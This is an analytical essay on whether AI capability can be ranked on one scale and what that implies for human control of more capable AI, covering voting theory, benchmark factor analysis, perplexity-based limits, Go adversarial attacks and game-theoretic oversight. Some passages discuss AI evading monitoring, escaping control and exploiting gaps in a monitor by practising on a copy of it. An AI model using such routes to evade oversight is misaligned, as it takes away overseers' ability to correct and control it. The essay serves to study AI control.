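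Another way to avoid choosing weights would be to require dominance over every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other in this sense. Suppose A dominates H. If A ever does better than H, there is a first situation in which the two act differently. Take an environment that leads both to that situation, then gives full reward forever to any agent that acts as H does there, and nothing to any other. H does better in that environment, so A doesn't dominate H. This holds even if A is the best planner imaginable and H is a very bad agent. Dominance is therefore useful only over a limited set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

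### Letting the tasks vote

Scores from different tasks may not be comparable. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that Legg and Hutter's formula assumes they are. Alexander instead records only which of two agents earned more reward in each environment, and treats each result as a vote.

Simple majority voting can fail with as few as three tasks:

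| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Coding | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Planning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A beats B at persuasion and planning. B beats C at persuasion and coding. C beats A at coding and planning. Majority voting therefore ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, so it can't identify a most capable agent. (Direct contests between agents can also produce cycles.)

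Other voting rules don't solve the problem if the number of tasks is finite. Arrow's theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, the only rules that always produce a consistent ranking of three or more options and satisfy both unanimity and independence are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. *Unanimity* means that if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group. *Independence* means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

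Here the dictator would be a single task. That would be a poor measure of intelligence because, as Alexander shows, for any agent and any single task, another agent can get the same reward by following a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to weighted averages because they use the size of each score as well as the order. In Alexander's vote, earning 10,000 more than a rival in some environment counts no more than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 doesn't really change the task. But the size of a difference can matter a lot for control. An AI system that did slightly better than people in most situations and caused a catastrophe in the rest could still win the vote.

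Alexander avoids both cycles and dictators by using infinitely many environments. The method relies on an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win the vote. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain ultrafilters as a kind of majority that obeys four rules:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
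- If a set doesn't win, all the remaining environments together do.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

The last rule prevents cycles, though ordinary majorities don't always satisfy it, because two majorities can share only one voter. Suppose A beats B on a winning set $X$, and B beats C on a winning set $Y$. Then A beats C in every environment in both sets. The rule makes that overlap a winning set, so A ranks above C.

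With finitely many tasks, the same rule always produces a dictator. In the three-task example, suppose that persuasion and planning form a winning set, and that persuasion and coding form another. Their overlap is persuasion alone, so persuasion decides every comparison. With infinitely many environments, there are also *free* ultrafilters, in which no single environment is a winning set by itself. These give a complete ranking with no cycles and no dictator. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies only to finitely many voters.

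However, nobody can write the ranking down. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that it is impossible to exhibit one. The ranking also depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. Suppose the environments are numbered, and A does better in all the even-numbered ones while H does better in all the odd-numbered ones. The even numbers are a winning set under some free ultrafilters and the odd numbers are under the rest, so either agent can rank as more intelligent. Alexander regards this as an advantage, since different choices might represent different kinds of intelligence.

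A finite set also never counts as winning under a free ultrafilter. If no environment appears twice, A could beat H in the first trillion environments and still rank below H because of the results in the rest. A dispute about control concerns the limited number of situations that people and an AI system will actually face, and those situations alone could never settle the ranking.

### What "superhuman" compares

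The word "superhuman" doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat. The mathematician I. J. Good's definition, quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), requires a machine to surpass any individual person, "however clever", at every intellectual activity. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform people's collective expertise.

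A group can be much more capable than any of its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give an economic model in which a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. They measure a team's competence by the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}.$$

This formula penalises weaknesses, because a product needs both good code and good documentation. The coder and the writer each have a competence of only 1.8 when working alone. Together they average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5. Whether an AI system counts as superhuman then depends on the comparison:

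| AI's skill at both coding and writing | More competent than either person alone (1.8)? | More competent than the pair (5)? | Better than the best expert in each field (9)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Imas and colleagues also include coordinators, who score 1 at both skills and so come last on any individual test. But adding one to a team of six specialists raises the team's output from about 83 to 91, because everyone works together better. Tests of individuals can therefore underestimate organisations, and an organisation will probably oversee any powerful AI. Many copies of an AI working together may also achieve more than one copy's test scores suggest.

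A comparison with humans also depends on which tools the humans have. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that better technology makes people more capable, so the human standard keeps moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and having it do the task. To exclude this, the paper sets the human standard as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. To count as a superintelligence, a system has to beat such groups reliably at virtually all tasks, and perhaps do so ten times faster.

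That is a sensible definition, but an overseer isn't limited to the technology of 2010. An AI system could pass this test and still be no match for an institution that used other powerful AI systems to help monitor it. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent if it would do no better with a large group of people helping it. A system could meet that standard and remain under control. The town council, for example, can't improve its AI system's pumping schedules, but it can still switch the system off.

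Definitions also differ on how many domains an AI must outperform people in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates his definition with a system that beats people in 17 of 20 domains. It contrasts this system with a "savant", such as a pocket calculator, that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few. People might still control the superintelligence if the three remaining domains included detecting sabotage and guarding the hardware. A savant at breaking into computers might escape their control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on a few dangerous abilities instead of a general threshold, and names cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research.

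A definition of "superhuman" that allows no exceptions can be hard to meet. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays worse than experts consider average. Ismail proves that no such AI can exist if the human is rational and can read the AI's strategy, but the AI can't predict the human's.

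The proof uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. An AI that nearly always stops at once earns less than ordinary players, who usually continue for a while. If the AI is willing to continue, a human who has read its strategy can use that to earn more than the AI. Either way, the AI fails the definition. But losing this one game is weak evidence about control, because the AI might still be better at everything an overseer needs to do. The human's advantage also comes from having read the AI's strategy, not from greater skill.

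Averaging over all possible problems can instead make the standard too easy to meet. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that AI may already be smarter than any human by this measure, since one person can learn only a small fraction of possible subjects. He finds the implications for control discouraging. But people could and did switch off the AI systems of 2020. If those systems were already more intelligent than any human, they are counterexamples to a general claim that people can't stop an AI more intelligent than themselves.

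### Which impossibility claims need a total order

Some claims about control only make sense if capability is a total order. One is that the less capable of any two parties can never control the other. Under dominance, this law doesn't apply to H and A, because neither is less capable. Under weighted averages, it applies, but its answer depends on the weights. With equal weights, it implies that H can't control A, and with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it implies that A can't control H. Whether H can control A doesn't depend on how anyone averages their scores, so a defender of the law has to explain why one particular set of weights predicts control. The choice of weights would matter less if agents that did better at one task usually did better at the others, which is an empirical question about test scores.

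The claim that people will lose control once AI passes "the human level" has the same problem. An AI system may overtake people at coding years before it overtakes them at running a factory, and it may overtake individuals before institutions. Without a total order, there may be no single moment when it becomes more capable than humanity.

The logic of Rudnick's argument holds even in a partial order, where some agents can't be ranked against each other, because nobody can be at least as intelligent as something that ranks strictly above them.

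But a partial order makes it harder to defend the premise that whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. In a partial order, someone who isn't might be incomparable to the machine, worse at most tasks but better at a few, and those few might be enough to limit it. In a total order, they would have to be less intelligent than the machine, and it may seem natural that they would fail to limit it. Rudnick describes superintelligence as far better than the best human minds in many general domains, which allows for people who are better at some tasks.

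Arguments about self-improvement depend on comparisons that carry over from one generation to the next. If each version of an AI system dominates the previous version on a fixed set of tasks, the last version dominates the first. But if each version only beats the previous one on a majority of tasks, the last could be worse than the first at every task. For example, suppose A is followed by C and then B, each of which beats its predecessor on a majority of the three tasks above. A new version that scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 beats B at persuasion and planning but is worse than A at all three tasks.

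The strongest pessimistic claims don't require a single ranking of all agents. Suppose an AI system were better than humans, with all their institutions and tools, at every task that matters for control. These tasks might include hiding and detecting sabotage, breaking into and protecting computers, and persuading people and seeing through persuasion. No weighting of these tasks would put humans ahead. Leike and Hutter's result wouldn't help humans either, because changing the reference machine changes an agent's score but not what the agent can do.

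Such a claim still needs a reason why losing at all these tasks means losing control. The council's system might beat the councillors at all of them and still be unable to interfere with the switch. Adding "stopping the other party when it resists" to the list of tasks would make "more capable" include being better at winning control. The claim that people can't control a more capable AI would then be true by definition and wouldn't help to predict which systems will escape. To make the claim informative, its proponents have to define "more capable" using abilities that researchers can measure without first knowing who would win, and then show how those abilities would defeat any overseer.

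A US bill announced in 2026 contains both kinds of definition. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the bill covers AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and a system could meet it while people could still easily stop the system. The bill also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This second test concerns control directly and doesn't require ranking agents, but to apply it, regulators would have to work out whether a system could overpower people.

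## Do AI test scores form one scale?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. When they do, most ways of weighting the tests rank the models in nearly the same order, so the choice of weights matters less. Researchers use two related techniques to measure how closely the scores agree.

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the *first component*, and its share of the total variance (a measure of spread) shows how well a single number summarises all the scores. Researchers first rescale the tests so that each has the same spread. If every pair of 12 tests has the same correlation $r$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship, the first component's share is

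$$\frac{1 + 11r}{12}.$$

For unrelated tests this is only 8 percent. If $r$ is 0.79, it is 81 percent.

*Factor analysis* treats each test score as the combined result of hidden *factors* that several tests share and things specific to that test. A *general factor* is a single factor that accounts for most of what the tests have in common. It doesn't have to be a real ability inside the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) points out that scores could also rise together because the models learned from the same texts, or because later models are better at everything.

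### One factor or several

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 to examine how many abilities a set of popular tests measures. The leaderboard gave scores for 421 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 tests of knowledge, coding, paid professional work and other skills. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Only one factor met a standard rule for keeping factors, which requires each to be larger than random data would produce.

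But several factors gave better predictions than one number. Zhu hid each of the four tests of economically useful work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 tests. With a linear method, the plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors, but these methods were less accurate overall.

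The two findings are compatible, because a second ability can be too small to pass the rule and still carry useful information. Neither finding shows that the better model wins on every test. When the first component explains 79.4 percent of the variance, a typical test correlates with it at about 0.89. If the scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will be in the opposite order on such a test from their order on the first component about 15 percent of the time. The chance is higher for models with similar overall scores. It could also be higher for abilities that the 12 tests don't cover, such as hiding sabotage from an overseer.

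### The tested models and the people left out

A general factor describes differences within a particular group of models. Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| New model 1 | 70 | 80 |
| New model 2 | 80 | 70 |

The coding and vision scores have a correlation of 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96 percent of the variance. But within each generation, the model that is better at coding is worse at vision. The first component mostly reflects progress between generations, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two new models.

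The same thing probably explains part of the general factor in real scores. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the variance the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero.

Krakauer looked for changes over time by analysing four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding separately for each period:

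| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating models that search deeply for solutions from models that recall a wide range of facts.

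Four models are too few to confirm this, as Krakauer acknowledges. The first component would explain between 50 and 67 percent of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated and the four models' scores were drawn at random from a bell curve, so 64 percent is about what chance alone would produce. The average correlation between the tests also fell, from 0.90 in the second period to 0.43 in the last, but the 0.43 comes from the same four models. When most models score close to 100 percent, tests distinguish less between them, which can weaken correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed. Zhu's larger and later sample still has a dominant first component, although it uses different tests.

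None of this includes people. Suppose a person takes the two tests in the example above and gets 15 for coding and 95 for vision. Their average of 55 puts them above both old models and below both new ones. Yet they are worse at coding and better at vision than every model, so their position on the scale is a poor guide to how their abilities compare with a model's.

Krakauer's scale for general ability runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the sample, to 100 for o1-preview, one of the strongest. Neither end is tied to human ability. Psychologists also find a general factor in people's test scores, where the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. But that factor describes how people differ, and strong and weak AI models may differ in quite different ways.

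### Putting every model on one scale

Most AI models haven't taken the same tests, which makes them hard to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

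$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

If $\alpha_b$ is 1 for two tests, and one model scores 50 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second, then by the formula the second test is one unit harder. If another model has taken only the second test and scores 73 percent, its capability is one unit above that test's difficulty. It is therefore two units more capable than the first model, and the formula predicts a score of 88 percent on the first test. By linking tests in this way, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They place GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

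These numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 27 percent more capable, because that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. They chose the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande. They also had to choose the size of a unit.

The formula predicts dominance between any two models with different values of $C_m$, meaning that the model with the higher value will score higher on *every* test. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they used one because it was the simplest version to try. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test but worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research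 organisation that tracks AI progress, found a second dimension in test scores that reflects a similar contrast, and nicknamed it "Claudiness". Models high on it tend to be good at carrying out long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics.

Ho and colleagues also connect their scale to task length, the time people take to do a task. They estimate that a model 0.55 units higher on the scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, can do tasks 7.6 times as long. This makes the scale easier to interpret, but it still doesn't show where people fall on it. A person who takes a week to do a task can still do it, so the time measures the task's difficulty rather than the limit of human ability.

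Models with the same score can also differ in how consistent they are. Suppose one model always fails on the same 3 percent of questions, while another has an independent 3 percent chance of failing each time it answers a question. Both average 97 percent. If they answer every question ten times, the first gets 97 percent of the questions right on all ten tries, and the second gets 74 percent. This matters when an overseer uses one AI system to monitor another, because a monitor that works on a single try may still miss something over thousands of tries.

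### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026, whether one number can measure capability became a practical question. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. They don't expect alignment to be enough, and warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

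The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

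Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the test looks at the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If the model gave the actual tokens probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

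$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

For example, if a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity the *pretraining loss*, because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of reducing it.

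The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the techniques used to build modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. On this view, the key to understanding progress is tracking perplexity, a measure of how well models predict. Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train a model can improve the model's predictions without using more computers.

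Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict computer code that they didn't see in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. It would have been hard to guess from those percentages that only the later model could do groundbreaking mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This makes it difficult to set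 a limit before a dangerous ability appears.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the publication of OpenAI's data and agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and get rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what they learn at this stage.

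Kaplan illustrates the problem by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal capability score, using figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site:

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

Any limit on loss strict enough to stop o3 would also stop GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower capability score. Almost no limit could separate GPT-4o from o1. The capability score is also a single number, and the web page *Epoch AI* describes it as an adaptation of Ho and colleagues' method, so it has the same difficulty with models that are strong in different areas. Still, the comparison shows that two reasonable ways to rank models can lead to different conclusions about which one a limit should stop.

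Kaplan raises two further objections. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, which would let it avoid a limit on loss while giving up almost nothing. Such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. He recommends also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

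Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, and the companies honestly kept to a fixed limit on perplexity, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. After ten years, AI would then be about as capable as it would otherwise have been after five. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to those companies, especially if they put all their effort into methods that the limit doesn't cover.

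Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even on the same text, how a model divides the text into tokens can change the result. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, a log-perplexity of 1 for the first is equivalent to 1.25 for the second. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still need a shared text that none of their models had seen in training.

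### Can one measure carry the limit?

Even if companies solved these practical problems, perplexity wouldn't measure how capable AI is *relative to people*, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. No point on the scale represents human ability. Researchers could ask programmers to guess the next token in the same code, but that would measure how well people guess code, not how well they oversee AI. The proposal also lets the limits loosen as people become more capable, but a model's perplexity doesn't depend on how capable people are.

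Perplexity could be more useful as a warning sign. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sudden improvement would be a good reason to test the model carefully. But passing a perplexity check wouldn't show that a model was safe, because o1 would have passed almost any check that GPT-4o passed.

One alternative is to set a separate limit for each of several measures, such as those Kaplan recommends, and to stop any model that crosses one of them. A low result on one measure then couldn't make up for a high result on another, so nobody would have to decide how much the ability to evade monitoring counts compared with the ability to do AI research. But every added measure is another chance to stop a harmless model, and people would still have to choose each limit.

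The first definition in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, has the opposite problem to perplexity because it compares AI with people but provides no scale. Companies couldn't avoid it by moving their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since it concerns what the finished system can do. A system could also qualify despite a few weaknesses, so the definition doesn't require all abilities to rise together. But even for a single task, regulators would have to decide what counts as matching people. Suppose people got 95 percent of a test's questions right on a single try and 92 percent right every time they were asked. An AI system that scored 97 percent on the first measure and 86 percent on the second would exceed human performance by one and fall short by the other.

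## When the weaker side can still win or set terms

Benchmarks give every AI system the same questions, but in a contest, how well one side does also depends on the opponent. A high rating against many opponents therefore may not predict the result against a particular one.

Chess and Go players use *Elo ratings*, which reduce each player's past results to one number. Ignoring draws, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has a predicted chance of winning of

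$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or 91 percent, and a lead of 800 points gives 99 percent.

Elo ratings cannot represent rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible for all three at once. Equal ratings would predict an even chance in every match, although every result is certain. Majority voting across tasks can produce the same kind of cycle, but this one comes from direct contests.

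### A ranked part and a cyclic part

Most contests are neither perfectly ranked nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every contest of this kind is the sum of a ranked part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be player $v$'s advantage over player $w$, measured here as the rating lead that would match $v$'s actual win rate. Then

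$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w).$$

The rating $f(v)$ is $v$'s average advantage over the population of players. The remainder, $c$, averages to zero for each player, so any extra advantage over some opponents is offset by a disadvantage against others.

For example, suppose P nearly always beats Q, Q nearly always beats R, and R usually beats P. Their ratings are 200, 0 and −200:

| Match | Ranked part | Cyclic part | Total advantage | First player's chance of winning |
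|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Q against R | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| P against R | 400 | −800 | −400 | 9% |

R wins 91 percent of games against P, even though P is rated 400 points higher. Ratings alone would predict that P wins 91 percent.

The ratings also depend on who else is playing. If an identical copy of R joins the population, P's rating falls to 50 and Q's rises to 250. Q now has the highest rating, although no player has got better or worse. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to preferences between language models' answers and proves that the split is unique for a fixed population. "More capable" can therefore have a definite meaning in a contest, but only relative to a particular set of opponents.

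Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a player who seems worse than everyone else may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was useless. Similarly, an AI system that has beaten every known opponent might still lose to a weak one it hasn't faced.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an opponent of this kind for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a program, the adversary, to beat a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. The adversary made only legal moves. During training it could see how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position, but not the numbers inside the network. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

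The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which made it far stronger than any human, the adversary won 72 percent. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. It otherwise played poorly, and human amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

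This was surprising partly because other researchers had argued that cycles matter less in games like Go as players improve. The cycle was still there even though KataGo was far better than any human.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from earlier attacks. Another alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The last replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which produced a program at about the level of the best humans. For each defence, the researchers trained new adversaries:

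| Defence | Program's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on earlier attacks | 512 | 91% |
| Training on earlier attacks, later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Of the two adversaries that attacked the nine-round program, one won 81 percent of its games and took less than 5 percent as much computing power to train as the program did. It won only 4 percent, however, when the program searched 4,096 steps. The other adversary won 42 percent and took 26 percent as much computing power to train as the program. The defences therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

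Known attacks were much easier to stop. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the Go result as an example of how vulnerable trained agents can be. A similar pattern has since appeared in a card game. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), agents that were closely matched in games against each other differed by 28 points when they faced an opponent trained to exploit them. That figure comes from one training run per defence, so it is less certain than the Go results.

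"More capable" in the Go studies means winning more often against ordinary opponents. The weaker player won most of its games against the stronger one but lost some, so it had no strategy that guaranteed a win. It also needed a lot of practice against an opponent that never changed. AI developers could practise on frozen copies of their own systems, but a system in use might keep learning, and people might not be able to withstand many losses before their first win. The same method could also work against people. An AI system worse than its overseers at most things might still find a gap in their monitoring, especially if it could practise on a copy of the monitor.

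### Fixing an opponent's score

A weaker party sometimes has a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the opponent. One example comes from the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

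Suppose an overseer H and an AI system A play this game over and over. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, prove that H can fix A's long-run average score at any value from 1 to 3. H needs to remember only the previous round. To fix A's average at 2, H can use these probabilities:

| Previous round | A's score | H's chance of cooperating next |
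|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 2/3 |
| H cooperated, A defected | 5 | 0 |
| H defected, A cooperated | 0 | 2/3 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/3 |

H's chance of cooperating next starts at 1 if H just cooperated and 0 if H just defected. It then falls by one-third of the amount by which A's last score exceeded the target of 2, or rises by one-third of the amount by which it fell short. For example, if A defects while H cooperates, A scores 3 points above the target, so H's chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 0.

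These changes can't add up to much, because H's chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1. Every point that A expects to gain above the target uses up one-third of that range, so after any number of rounds $T$,

$$\left| E[\text{A's total score}] - 2T \right| \le 3.$$

*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves this bound for every strategy A could use, including those that depend on the whole history of the game. After 100 rounds, A's expected total must be between 197 and 203. A could be lucky in a particular series of games, but no amount of intelligence or memory would raise its expected total above 203.

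For example, if A always cooperates, H cooperates two-thirds of the time in the long run, and A averages 2/3 × 3 = 2. If A always defects, H cooperates a quarter of the time, and A averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. But H averages 3.67 in the first case and only 0.75 in the second. Press and Dyson prove that H can't fix its own score. H therefore controls A's score, but A still strongly influences H's. A also has no incentive to cooperate, because it averages 2 either way.

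Fixing an opponent's score is also different from being good at the game. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found that no single one did well across a wide range of settings.

H can give A a reason to cooperate by using a different strategy that ensures H's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as A's does. A then does best by always cooperating, which gives H about 3.73 and A about 1.91. Press and Dyson call this extortion. It is less secure if A realises that H might change strategy, because A could keep defecting, which would hold both players to an average of 1, until H offered a fairer split. H's position is strongest if H has set the strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", because A's ability to reason about H is useful only if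 H can still respond to A's resistance.

The game also has to last long enough. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) shows that H can enforce less when future rounds matter less or are less likely to happen, and that remembering more than one round doesn't let H enforce more. With these payoffs, H can still hold A to an expected 2 points per round if the game has an even chance of continuing after each round. H can't do this in a single-round game, because A would always get more by defecting.

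"More capable" can mean almost anything in this theorem, including having a better memory or planning better, as long as A is limited to the game's two moves. H controls only A's score. The guarantee holds because H's choices affect A's score and A can't change the rules. It wouldn't apply to an AI system that could leave the game, alter the payoffs or achieve its goals elsewhere. An overseer who hands out an AI system's rewards is in H's position only while the system pursues those rewards and can't get them any other way.

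### How much memory an opponent needs

If H fixes an opponent's score in the prisoner's dilemma, a larger memory gives the opponent no advantage, but in other games it can eventually help the opponent learn H's habits. Ben-Porath (1991) asks how much larger the memory has to be to help in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*.

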